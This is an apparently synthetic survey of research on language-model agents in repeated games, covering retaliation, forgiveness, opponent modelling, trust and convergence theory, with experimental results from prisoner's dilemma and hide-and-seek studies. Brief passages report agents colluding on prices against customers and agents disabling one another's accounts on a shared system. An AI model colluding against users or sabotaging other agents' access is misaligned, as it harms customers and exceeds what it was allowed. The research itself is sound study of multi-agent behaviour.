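# Opponent modelling, retaliation and trust among language-model agents in repeated interaction

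## What changes when language-model agents meet repeatedly

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. It becomes an agent when another program runs it in a loop, giving it a description of a situation, treating its reply as an action, and adding the result to the text for its next reply. Companies now use such agents to buy goods, negotiate and write software, and increasingly the other party is also an agent.

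Agents that meet repeatedly have a record of each other's conduct, while agents that meet only once have little to go on beyond their instructions. An agent can use that record to predict what the other will do, punish it, forgive it, side with it against a third party, or decide how much of what it says to accept without checking. Researchers study these behaviours mostly through small games with explicit payoffs, because they can then measure exactly what an agent lost by a choice and what a better one would have earned.

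### Fixed weights, changing context

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its replies. In most experiments on repeated play, these weights stay fixed from round to round (a round is one turn in which every agent acts once). Only the model's context, the text it receives with each call, changes.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. The prompt contained the rules, a history that grew by one entry per round, and a request for the next move. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, used a similar prompt. It listed the payoffs, gave a 70% chance that the game would continue after each round, showed the ten most recent rounds, and asked for step-by-step reasoning that ended in one action. It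 did not name the game or the type of opponent, so the agent had to work out from the history whom it was facing.

The experimenter decides how many past rounds an agent can see, which can change how its opponent appears. With a ten-round window, an agent in round 25 sees only rounds 15 to 24. If it defected first in round 12 and the other player has punished it ever since, the agent sees an opponent that always defects but not the defection that caused this. It has no other memory of the earlier rounds.

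Some agents also carry text from one episode (a whole sequence of rounds) to the next. In *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (2026), agents bid in sealed-bid auctions and revise written libraries of skills as they gain experience. All bidders revise at once, so a revision that beat earlier versions of its rivals may lose once they have revised too.

Any learning during an episode happens in context, meaning that the weights stay the same and the agent's actions change because its input text changes. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models on a repeated game of 100 rounds. The models played half the time against other learners and half the time against randomly drawn simple strategies, and were never told which kind of opponent they faced. The trained agents inferred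 the type of opponent within an episode and moved to the best response, the action with the highest expected payoff given what the other player is expected to do. When the researchers told the agents which kind of opponent they faced, or removed the varied opponents, training ended in mutual defection.

Unlike those networks, which learned one game from scratch, general-purpose chat models do not always adapt to the history in their context. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested open models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters in a ten-round public goods game, in which four players decide how much to pay into a shared pot. People typically contribute less as the rounds go on, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every size. Teo concludes that the models picked a level of play to suit the category of game and then held it.

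### One game, played once and played on

The standard test is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points; if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Defecting therefore always raises a player's own score for that round and lowers the other's. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used these payoffs in his computer tournaments of the 1980s. Over two rounds, mutual cooperation earns each player 6 points, while taking turns exploiting each other earns each 5.

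In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more whatever the other player does, 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. One prompt is enough to test whether a model acts on this, and current models do. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four one-shot dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The newer models defected almost every time, while the older GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

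The same models then played the same dilemmas repeatedly, with three past rounds visible and an 80% chance of another round. Their average payoff was 59% of the way from the payoff when everyone defects to the payoff when everyone cooperates, compared with 7% in the one-shot version. The one-shot replies therefore don't show that current models are generally uncooperative, since defecting is sensible when there are no future rounds.

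An isolated prompt can also describe an invented past. *From Apology to Action* (2026), which examines whether agents apologise and then cooperate, uses scenarios of this kind, each an independent instance of the prisoner's dilemma. This method makes it easy to change one detail while holding the rest constant. But it leaves out consequences, because the agent did not create the history it reads and never faces a reaction to its reply.

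Affonso describes a ten-round game that has reached round 7. The agent and the other player both cooperated for four rounds, then the other player defected twice while the agent kept cooperating. The agent has 12 points and the other player has 22. Given this record, GPT-5 Nano defected, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro cooperated and wrote about long-run benefit and trust.

Single replies are a poor guide to a model's behaviour even here. Across all its cooperation games, Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8% of the rounds that followed cooperation by the other player and in only 4.5% of those that followed a defection. For Gemini 3 Pro the figures were 77.5% and 2.8%, so the patient replies in the illustration were unusual for both models. Both mostly cooperated in round 1, so no first-round prompt could have separated them, but in round 10, when no punishment can follow, Opus 4.6 still cooperated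 57% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro never did.

### The named strategies

Whether the agent should defect in round 7 depends on what kind of player it faces. Experimenters often replace the other player with a scripted opponent, a program that follows a fixed rule, and the same few rules recur across the literature.

| Strategy | Rule | Reply to one defection, if the other player cooperates from then on |
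|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates in every round | Goes on cooperating |
| Always defect | Defects in every round | Goes on defecting, as before |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates first, then copies the other player's last move | Defects once, then cooperates again |
| Grim trigger | Cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for good | Defects for the rest of the game |
| Win-stay lose-shift (also "Pavlov") | Cooperates first; repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3, switches after earning 1 or 0 | Goes on defecting, because defection now earns 5; returns to cooperation only after a round in which both defect |

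Tit-for-tat won both of Axelrod's tournaments, and it won again when Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reran the second from its surviving code in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. Axelrod attributed its success partly to its being nice (never the first to defect), provocable (ready to retaliate) and forgiving (able to return to cooperation). Grim trigger is also nice and provocable, but it never returns to cooperation after a defection. Both strategies can keep a self-interested partner cooperating through the threat of retaliation if the game is likely enough to continue.

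The round-7 record fits none of the five rules. Always defect would have defected from the start, and the other four would have had no reason to defect against an agent that had cooperated throughout. A player that tossed a coin each round would produce that exact sequence once in 64 games. The other player is more likely testing how much the agent will tolerate, by defecting and watching what the agent does in rounds 8 and 9.

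### Four behaviours

The everyday words for these behaviours (trust, punishment, grudge) describe patterns of action and carry no claim about feelings.

*Opponent modelling* means estimating how another agent will act, or the strategy, aims or beliefs behind its actions. For instance, an agent that has seen its opponent copy the agent's previous moves predicts that if it defects now, the opponent will defect in the next round. The method proposed in *SOM* (2026) has the model do both explicitly, first inferring why the other player acted as it did and then predicting its next action.

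*Retaliation* is a harmful act against another agent in response to something it did earlier. For example, an agent retaliates if it cooperates for five rounds and then defects in the sixth because the other player defected in the fifth. *Forgiveness* is a return to cooperation after the other agent has defected.

*Calibrated trust* means relying on a partner to a degree that fits the evidence about it, the effort of checking, and the consequences of being wrong. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a listener hears reports from four scouts, one of which lies at a fixed rate. A calibrated listener discounts that scout once the others contradict it but keeps relying on the rest. Distrusting everyone would not do as well. In a companion test, one agent in a group holds the decisive fact, and the group fails unless the others believe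 it.

A *coalition* is a subset of agents that favour one another over the rest, with or without an explicit agreement. Two agents form a coalition if they always let each other's jobs go first on a shared machine. *Collusion* is coordination against customers, users or the rules the agents were given. For example, Anthropic's simulated sellers matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board, without a private channel.

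### Retaliation by the victim and by the culprit

Reports often use "retaliation" for two different acts. Suppose agent A defects in round 5 while B cooperates. B responds by defecting in round 6, while A cooperates, and A responds by defecting in round 7. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) defines retaliation as defecting in the round immediately after the other player defects. Retaliation defined this way is easy to count, but it includes both B's defection in round 6 and A's in round 7.

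When agent A injures agent B and B punishes it, B's response can protect cooperation by discouraging defection. If A then strikes back, it protects defectors by discouraging punishment. The difference grows once agents can accuse and report one another as well as choose moves, because an agent that expects to be attacked for speaking up has a reason to stay silent. The term "retaliation" is best kept for the victim's response. A *counter-attack by an exposed agent* is an attack by an agent that was caught on whoever accused, punished or reported it.

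Distinguishing retaliation from unprovoked punishment requires a record of who did what first. Teo's public goods game let players pay to reduce one another's earnings after seeing the contributions. In such games, a free rider that punishes a generous contributor may be retaliating against someone who punished it in an earlier round. The same punishment in round 1 cannot be retaliation, because nobody has been punished yet.

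### Why the same move has several explanations

When an agent defects after the other player has defected, its reason is ambiguous even if the order of events is clear. It may be punishing the other player to restore cooperation. It may be protecting itself, because if it expects another defection, defecting earns 1 point and cooperating earns 0. Or it may be copying, because language models continue patterns, and a context full of lines ending in "Defect" makes another such line more likely.

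Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube stopped a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model after each sentence of its written reasoning, asked it multiple-choice questions about the opponent's type and the next action, and recorded the probability of each answer. Against tit-for-tat, the average probability that the model gave to the true type fell from 0.56 in the first ten rounds to 0.43 in the last ten, while its probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73. As mutual defections accumulated in the visible history, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for always defect. Defecting is the right reply to always defect but the wrong one to tit-for-tat, so much of what a count of moves would classify as retaliation was self-protection against a misidentified opponent.

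Conversely, an agent that has cooperated in every visible round cannot tell whether its opponent is playing always cooperate, tit-for-tat, grim trigger or win-stay lose-shift, because all four would have cooperated in all of those rounds. Only a defection could separate them, and grim trigger would respond to one by defecting for the rest of the episode.

The case for copying rests largely on *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which models played up to 500 rounds with between 0 and 80 rounds of history visible. In the prisoner's dilemma, one model, GPT-OSS-20B, cooperated 92% of the time with two rounds visible and 21% with eighty. In a separate trust game, the researchers kept the history at eighty rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation, and cooperation largely returned. This rules out the length of the text alone as the cause. It doesn't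 show that the models were copying, because an agent that was punishing its partner or protecting itself would also cooperate again once the defections were gone from the record. The collapse was also often milder when the models answered without written reasoning, which is odd if they were only continuing a pattern. A sharper test would keep the record of defections but announce a new partner. Punishment would then have no target, while an agent that was copying should keep defecting.

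In the simulations of *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), the software records a defection if it cannot read an agent's reply after one retry, so a recorded defection may not be the agent's choice.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Game theory identifies which strategies would benefit players if they reasoned well. Researchers can compare a model's behaviour with these strategies, but the theory doesn't show how any given model behaves.

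Researchers can use scripted opponents to test whether an agent can work out whom it is playing, because they know the true rule and can check the agent's estimate against it. Scripts don't adapt, however, so researchers need games between agents to see whether punishment escalates or dies down when both sides respond. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses both designs, with each model playing ten-round games against four fixed policies and against a matched copy of itself. Playing copies against each other also introduces a distortion. In a prisoner's dilemma with messages, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which a mixed population might not do. Wording can also distort the results, so *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims* holds the game fixed while varying the persona, the framing and the format of the memory.

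Experiments that charge agents for checking on a partner test whether an agent's reliance on that partner follows the evidence, which a count of cooperative moves cannot show. Games with promises and hidden roles let agents lie, accuse each other, form alliances and counter-attack. Simulated markets test whether agents reach price agreements and whether they keep them when they are tempted to undercut each other.

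Agents on shared computer systems can take actions that no experimenter gave them as options. Anthropic had three agents rewrite the same program, each in a different language, and they disabled one another's accounts. Such settings are the closest to real use, but they also make causes hardest to isolate because nobody has worked out the best response in advance.

Matched comparisons, which run the same model alone and among others, can test whether the group itself makes a difference. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that a group can have dangerous capabilities that none of its members has, and that tests of single agents cannot show how a group will develop. The only multi-agent tests Anderson found in the system cards that accompany new models were some basic capability evaluations for Anthropic's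 Opus 5 and one competitive business simulation, Vending Bench Arena.

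## What theory predicts about retaliation and learning about an opponent

With Axelrod's payoffs, defecting against a cooperative partner earns 2 extra points in that round. Whether it raises the player's total payoff depends on how the partner responds and how likely the game is to continue. Game theorists write T for the temptation payoff (5), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1), S for the sucker's payoff (0), and δ for the probability that another round follows the current one. Future payoffs are multiplied by δ for each round ahead, so earning 3 points in every round gives an expected total of 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

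### When the threat of punishment is enough

Suppose the partner plays grim trigger. A player that always cooperates expects 3/(1 − δ). A player that defects gets 5 now and at most 1 in each later round, because the partner defects from then on, so its total is at most 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation earns at least as much when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 1/2. The general threshold is (T − R)/(T − P).

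Tit-for-tat needs a higher δ than grim trigger to sustain cooperation because its punishment ends as soon as the other player cooperates again. A player can defect, cooperate for one round while being punished, and then defect again. Repeating this earns 5, 0, 5, 0, ..., which is worth 5/(1 − δ²). Steady cooperation is worth at least as much only if 3(1 + δ) ≥ 5, so δ must be at least 2/3, or in general (T − R)/(R − S). Between the two thresholds, grim trigger deters defection and tit-for-tat does not. At δ = 0.6, steady cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner is worth 7.5 points, alternating is worth 7.8, and permanent defection is worth 6.5.

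The thresholds depend on the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma from *CoopEval*, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, both are 1/2. This is well below the 80% chance of continuation in its repeated games, so cooperation there could be entirely self-interested. The argument fails if both players know which round is last, because a defection in that round cannot be punished. Each player then expects a defection in the last round whatever happens earlier, so a defection in the round before cannot be punished either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

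Two grim-trigger players are in a Nash equilibrium when δ is above the threshold, meaning that neither can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Two players that always defect are also in a Nash equilibrium. The folk theorem generalises this. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) states that, in games with two players and two actions, for any feasible pair of average payoffs that is better for both players than the one-shot equilibrium, some equilibrium gives them those payoffs if δ is close enough to 1. Theory therefore allows patient agents to cooperate but does not predict that they will, and what they do depends on what each expects of the other.

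### One accidental defection

Suppose two tit-for-tat players have been cooperating and B defects once by mistake.

| Round | A | B | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (B's mistake) | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |
| 2 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 |

If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the defection passes back and forth, and both players' average payoff falls from 3 to 2.5. Only another mistake can end the cycle, and it may lock both players into mutual defection instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry notes that if mistakes keep happening, however rarely, two tit-for-tat players in a long game average the same as two players who choose by coin toss, (5 + 3 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2.25. Among language-model agents, an unreadable reply that the software records as a defection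 is enough to start the cycle.

When Knight and colleagues reran Axelrod's second tournament with a 1% chance of flipping each move, the average cooperation rate fell from 0.75 to 0.65. Tit-for-tat, which had won 63% of the error-free reruns, lost its lead. An entry by Otto Borufsen, which plays much like tit-for-tat but can break out of alternating or mutual defection, came tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat. Knight and colleagues say the comparison is a little unfair, because the original entrants might have written more forgiving programs if they had known about the errors.

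The echo also shows that a tit-for-tat player can do better by not carrying out its threat. In round 2, A can retaliate and start the cycle, which is worth 5/(1 − δ²) to A, or ignore the mistake and return to mutual cooperation, which is worth 3/(1 − δ). These are the same two quantities as before, so ignoring the mistake is better whenever δ is above 2/3. But tit-for-tat deters deliberate defection only if δ is at least 2/3. Above that threshold, the threat works, but carrying it out against another tit-for-tat player earns the punisher fewer points than ignoring the mistake. At δ = 0.8, A earns 13.9 points by retaliating and 15 by ignoring the mistake.

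A pair of strategies is subgame perfect if it remains an equilibrium after every possible history, including histories the strategies would never produce. After a single defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting, and *A Compositional Coalgebraic Semantics of Strategic Games* (2017) uses this alternating sequence to show that a tit-for-tat pair is a Nash equilibrium but not subgame perfect. Grim trigger is subgame perfect if both players defect forever after the first defection by either of them, since a player facing permanent defection gains nothing by cooperating alone. However, one mistaken defection then leaves both players with 1 point a round for the rest of the game.

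### Strategies as two numbers

Many rules lie between these extremes. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, study reactive strategies, which respond only to the other player's last move. Two numbers describe each strategy: p, the chance of cooperating after the other player cooperated, and q, the chance after it defected. Always cooperate is (1, 1), always defect is (0, 0), and tit-for-tat is (1, 0). Grim trigger is not reactive because it needs a longer memory, and neither is win-stay lose-shift, which also depends on the player's own last move.

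Generous tit-for-tat keeps p at 1 and raises q above 0. Two kinds of exploitation limit how far q can rise in a long game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A player that defects once and then cooperates gains 2 points, then loses 3 points in the next round with probability 1 − q. Deterring this requires 3(1 − q) ≥ 2, so q can be at most 1/3. A player that always defects averages 5q + (1 − q) points per round, which stays at or below 3 if q is at most 1/2. The lower limit applies, so the most generous safe strategy forgives one defection in three on average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general formula, due to Molander, but mistakenly prints 25% for these payoffs. With q at 1/3, one accidental defection sets off two more on average before a player forgives one.

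Wolfe and Plotkin use a simpler payoff rule, in which cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c and raises the other player's by a larger amount b. If an agent cooperates more often, its partner's long-run rate of cooperation rises by p − q times as much, where p and q are the partner's probabilities of cooperating after the agent cooperates and after it defects. Cooperating more therefore raises the agent's own payoff only if p − q is greater than c/b. Always cooperate and always defect both have a difference of 0, so cooperating with either only lowers the agent's payoff. An agent needs to estimate how much its partner's cooperation depends on its own, not just how often its partner cooperates.

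They also simulated 2,500 selfish learners with random starting strategies and c/b of 1/2. At each step, every learner adjusted its p and q in the direction that most improved its payoff against the whole population. The population ended at always defect when all learners had the same learning rate, and at generous tit-for-tat with q near 1/2 when their rates differed. In both cases forgiveness first fell almost to zero. The outcome then depended on whether enough highly reciprocal players remained, and slow learners were the ones that had kept their high p. Varying the learning rates only after this point didn't restore cooperation. Small random noise in the updates also led learners with equal rates to cooperate. These learners change their strategies between games, so the result bears more on training agents against one another than on what an agent with fixed weights does within an episode.

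### Inferring an opponent's type

An agent that doesn't know its opponent's strategy can start with a list of possible strategies and update how likely it considers each one as it observes the opponent's choices. Suppose an opponent chooses A or B in each round. Type 1 chooses A with probability 0.28 and type 2 with probability 0.63, and the agent initially considers the types equally likely. The agent then observes A, A, B.

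Type 1 would produce this sequence with probability 0.28 × 0.28 × 0.72 = 0.056, and type 2 with probability 0.63 × 0.63 × 0.37 = 0.147. By Bayes' rule, the probability of type 2 is 0.147/(0.056 + 0.147), or about 0.72, down from 0.84 after the second A. The probability that the opponent chooses A next is 0.72 × 0.63 + 0.28 × 0.28, or about 0.53. If the agent earns a point for guessing the next move correctly, it should guess A, though B is almost as likely.

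Estimating an opponent's type and choosing an action that follows from that estimate are separate abilities, and an agent could fail at either.

### Strategies that look the same

The two types in this example ignore what the agent does, so the agent can learn which one it faces by watching. Strategies that react are harder to learn about, because the agent's own moves determine what evidence it gets. As long as the agent cooperates, each cooperation it sees is equally probable under tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always cooperate, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, however many rounds they play.

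How much the agent loses by defecting to tell these opponents apart depends on which one it faces. Suppose δ is 0.8 and the agent defects once, cooperates until the replies show which opponent it faces, and then plays the best response. The table compares this strategy with cooperating throughout, which earns 15 points against each of the three.

| Opponent | What the agent sees after its defection | Value of probing | Gain or loss |
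|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperation continues, so it can defect from then on | 23.4 | +8.4 |
| Tit-for-tat | One defection, then cooperation | 14.6 | −0.4 |
| Grim trigger | Defection in every round | 7.6 | −7.4 |

Defecting once to test a partner's strategy loses little against tit-for-tat, but against grim trigger it permanently ends the partner's cooperation. This probing raises an agent's expected payoff only if the agent thinks always cooperate is nearly as likely as grim trigger, or more likely. A rational agent may therefore never learn its partner's strategy, which doesn't lower its payoff as long as it keeps cooperating.

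Designers of tournament programs faced the same choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a three-move opening that can identify any of a list of well-known strategies. The program defects, then does the opposite of the opponent's first move, then cooperates. The first defection rules out cooperation with grim trigger. Li's program Adaptive Pavlov, which entered one of the anniversary tournaments of 2004 and 2005, opened with six rounds of tit-for-tat instead. This opening couldn't distinguish between strategies that never defect first, so the program gave up the chance to exploit unconditional cooperators. It won because Li had guessed correctly that few unconditional cooperators would enter.

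### "Reasonably reasoning" agents

If agents can learn what their opponents will do and respond well, repeated play should settle into a stable pattern. Kalai and Lehrer proved a version of this in 1993 for players that update by Bayes' rule and always choose an exact best response. Language models sample their replies from a distribution, so they don't fit that description. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) extends the result to agents that meet two weaker conditions: they update their beliefs about opponents' strategies by Bayes' rule, and their plans eventually come arbitrarily close to a best response to those beliefs. Both conditions need to hold only along the history that actually occurs. This restriction matters because Nachbar showed in 1997 that players often cannot learn to predict, and respond optimally to, every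 history that might have occurred.

The theorem also requires a "grain of truth", meaning that an agent's initial beliefs must not give zero probability to anything that can really happen. It assumes that all players see all actions and that the game has no fixed end, and it excludes a class of adversarial games, which Kang illustrates with rock-paper-scissors. Under these assumptions, with probability 1, play eventually stays close to some approximate Nash equilibrium of the remaining game. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium, and for the prisoner's dilemma, permanent mutual defection would satisfy it.

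One objection is that the agents are all learning at once, so each is trying to predict opponents whose behaviour keeps changing. Kang replies that an opponent's way of learning is part of its strategy. If the opponent's initial beliefs, updating and decision rule are fixed at the start, they amount to a single rule that maps every history to a move, and the agent can learn about that rule.

Kang then proposes a procedure that language models might plausibly follow. The agent draws one opponent strategy at random, in proportion to its current beliefs, and plays a best response as if that strategy were certain. In the example with types 1 and 2, the agent would guess A 72% of the time and B 28% of the time. It would be correct about 51% of the time, compared with 53% if it always guessed A. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, Kang proves that the loss from this procedure, judged by the agent's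 own beliefs, is at most the chance that two independent draws would differ, which is 0.40 here. The loss shrinks towards zero as the evidence increasingly favours one strategy.

An agent that predicts only its opponent's next move and responds to that prediction has the weaker guarantee that its play converges to an equilibrium of the one-shot game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that equilibrium is mutual defection, because defecting is the best response to either move.

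Kang tested these predictions with Qwen 3.5-27B, an open model, playing against a copy of itself in five games, including a prisoner's dilemma and games about promotions and product quality. Each game was run 20 times, and each run lasted at least 200 rounds, then had a 75% chance of continuing after each round. The model either chose an action directly with its reasoning switched off, predicted the next move and then acted, or followed the sampling procedure. In that procedure, it picked the opponent's strategy from a list, and simulated play was then used to choose the best reply from a set of candidates.

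Over rounds 190 to 200, every combination of game and method reached play consistent with some equilibrium, except direct choice in the product-quality game, which scored 0%. In a second test, the prompt described a particular cooperative strategy for both players and told the agent to expect its opponent to follow it. Agents using the sampling procedure kept to the cooperative path in 99.5% to 100% of late rounds, while agents using the other two methods never did. When the agents had to learn their payoffs from noisy private observations, the sampling procedure scored 73% to 79% and the other two methods scored at most 15%.

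The second test shows that the procedure can carry out a cooperative plan once the agent has favourable beliefs. It doesn't show that agents would form those beliefs themselves, and Kang presents the test as conditional on them. It also doesn't show that the model can work out a best response unaided, because the simulated play did that.

### Assumptions that real agents may break

The sampling procedure's guarantee holds only if the agent eventually rules out every strategy on its list that would call for a different plan. Always cooperate and tit-for-tat call for different plans, but an agent that only cooperates can never tell them apart. Kang's test lists avoid this problem by leaving out strategies that would look the same as the target. If such strategies were on the list, an agent that draws a new strategy each round would sometimes draw always cooperate and therefore defect. If it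 gives that strategy a 10% probability, it has a 65% chance of defecting at least once in ten rounds of otherwise unbroken cooperation. Against grim trigger, a single defection would end cooperation for good. The result might still be an equilibrium, but one with much lower payoffs.

The list must also contain the opponent's true strategy. This is doubtful even in Kang's tests, where the opponent is another agent that draws strategies at random, so it doesn't exactly match any fixed rule on the list. Outside the laboratory, an operator can change an agent's instructions or replace its model during the interaction.

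The test lists contain only deterministic rules, so an agent that strictly follows Bayes' rule permanently discards a strategy after one move that contradicts it. A single accidental defection would then eliminate the opponent's true strategy. Giving every strategy a small chance of error avoids this, and Kang mentions it as useful in practice.

Real agents may not update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Experiments with scripted opponents have found models failing to infer an opponent's type or failing to act on it. For example, the 14-billion-parameter model became less sure that it was facing tit-for-tat as the rounds went by. A short window of visible history makes this worse because it removes evidence that an agent using Bayes' rule would accumulate.

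The theorem guarantees eventual convergence but gives no bound on how long it takes. Kang scored play after 190 rounds, whereas many experiments with language-model agents stop after ten.

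## Experiments with scripted opponents: can an agent work out whom it is playing?

When an agent plays a scripted opponent, the experimenter can calculate the exact probability of each of the opponent's moves before every round. Researchers can compare the agent's forecast with that probability, and separately compare its move with the best response to its own forecast. These comparisons show whether the agent misjudged the opponent or chose the wrong reply, which its score alone doesn't show.

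Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, describe each round as a chain in which the agent reads the history, forecasts the opponent's next move, finds the best response to that forecast, acts, and receives a payoff, which joins the history. They use a hide-and-seek game in which both players choose left or right at the same time. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the hider's payoffs are the reverse.

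Suppose the agent is the seeker and the opponent hides on the left with probability 0.6. An agent that forecasts 0.9 looks left and earns an average of 0.2 points a round, or 10 points over a 50-round match. An agent that forecasts 0.4 looks right and loses an average of 10 points over the match, even though 0.4 is closer to the true probability than 0.9.

Xie and colleagues score forecasts by mean squared error, the average squared gap between the forecast and the true probability. When the true probability is 0.6, forecasts of 0.9 and 0.4 have squared errors of 0.09 and 0.04. The baseline, a constant forecast of 0.5 that ignores the history, has an error of 0.01. An agent can still earn more by acting on a less accurate forecast than the baseline, because a forecast of 0.5 gives it no reason to prefer either place.

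### Agents that beat simple scripts

Payoffs alone show that some agents detect patterns. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had four models play 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 scripts. Random play wins a third of the time against any opponent, so an agent can win more often only by finding a pattern in its opponent's moves. Seven scripts followed a fixed pattern in 90% of rounds, such as playing whatever would have beaten the agent's last move. The other eight tracked the agent's habits and played to counter them.

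Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people had against the same scripts in an earlier experiment, probably because they found the patterns sooner. Neither the people nor any model did much better than chance against the most complex fixed pattern. The open model GPT OSS 120B won less often as the games went on, and Wang and colleagues suggest that it struggles with long histories. They also note that GPT-3.5 did no better than random play in a similar ten-round test published in 2024.

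Wang and colleagues wanted to find out what kind of opponent model could produce these choices. They used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model writes and revises programs, to search for short programs that predicted each player's next move. The program that best fitted people counted how often the opponent had played each of the three moves. The programs for the two Gemini models kept separate counts for each previous move by the opponent, and the program for GPT 5.1 did so for each pair of previous moves. Wang and colleagues treat these programs as hypotheses, since a program can predict a model's choices without resembling its computation.

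None of the programs allowed for an opponent that was modelling the agent in return. This fits the results against the two hardest of the scripts that countered the agent's habits, where the three stronger models did only slightly better than random play. People and GPT OSS 120B did worse than random.

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) covers 2,099 agents from four model families in two economic games. GPT-5 agents adjusted how many levels deep they reasoned to suit the opponent's sophistication and outperformed people, though results differed greatly by provider and model size. The researchers again inferred the agents' reasoning by fitting models to their choices, whereas Xie and colleagues asked the agents directly and checked the answers.

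### Opponents that model the agent

Xie and colleagues tested agents against six main scripts, each in 20 matches of 50 rounds. Three were simple: a biased coin, a learner that favours whichever move has worked, and win-stay lose-shift. The other three estimate the agent's next move by Bayesian updating and play against it. The zero-order script learns how often the agent chooses each place. The first-order script assumes that the agent is learning the script's habits in the same way, and the second-order script allows for agents that reason one level further. For these three, the simulator gives the probability that the script will go left in each round and the script's estimate of the probability that the agent will.

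Larger models did not reliably do better against the second-order script. As seeker, the open model Qwen2.5 averaged −4.9 points per match with 3 billion parameters and −13.0 with 72 billion, which means the larger version won only 37% of rounds. Tossing a coin would average zero, so the larger version was predictable enough for the script to exploit.

Xie and colleagues then trained the 7-billion-parameter version on 9,600 recorded decisions, each labelled with the reply that would have won. Against the second-order script, its average score as seeker rose from −13.5 to +2.3. As hider it still lost, but by an average of 1.2 points instead of 14.4. A second version, which also learned to write down the opponent's strategy and next move before acting, improved in both roles. But on six recorded ten-round histories, that version's forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.131, down from 0.168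 before training but far worse than the constant forecast's 0.052. Its reports of the script's belief about the agent were also less accurate than the constant, with an error of 0.016 against 0.011. Overconfidence can't fully explain the poor forecasts, because within a match the forecasts tended to move in the opposite direction from the true probability.

The better play also didn't carry over to every opponent. Against GPT-5.4, the version trained only on actions averaged +1.9 as seeker and −14.7 as hider.

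Some failures arose when a model chose its response to the move it had predicted. When Xie and colleagues had an untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 write out each step, its final action always matched the action it had named as best. But as seeker, which should look where it expects the opponent to be, it named the right action for its own prediction in only 394 of 1,000 decisions. As hider, which should go elsewhere, it did so in 959. In both roles it mostly chose the opposite of the move it had predicted, which suits only a hider.

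A version trained with rewards for accurate forecasts and consistent steps had the reverse problem. Its steps followed from one another at least about 99% of the time, but its forecasts were worse than the constant forecast (0.117 against 0.078), and it lost 4.4 points per match on average.

For GPT-5.4, the hard step was inferring the opponent's beliefs. Xie and colleagues gave it recorded histories, so its answers couldn't affect what happened next. When the prompt included the scripted opponent's exact rules, 96.3% of its forecasts were within 0.001 of the true probability, so it could do the arithmetic. When the prompt gave neither the rules nor the script's identity, its mean squared error over 24 matches was 0.064. When the prompt also asked for the script's belief about the agent, the error was 0.059, a difference that could easily be chance.

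The reported beliefs had a squared error of 0.027, about twice the 0.013 from always answering 0.5. The reports were typically off by about 0.16, compared with about 0.11 for the constant answer. Always answering 0.5 is hard to beat because the scripts' true beliefs were rarely far from 0.5, so a report that moves in the right direction can still have a larger error if it moves too far.

In a further test on 54 decisions, Xie and colleagues replaced GPT-5.4's own estimate of the script's belief with the true one. The model's forecast error fell from 0.043 to 0.015, and it chose the best action 96.3% of the time, up from 66.7%. Its choices were much worse when it was given beliefs from other matches, so the improvement depended on the content of the belief and not just on being given a number.

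Turning such a belief into an action is simple. If a hider expects the agent to look left, it will probably hide on the right, so the agent should look right. GPT-5.4 could do this, but it often couldn't work out from the history what the hider expected. A separate predictor, trained on similar games, reached an error of 0.019, compared with 0.059 for GPT-5.4. That training gave the predictor an advantage, but its result shows that the histories did contain usable evidence.

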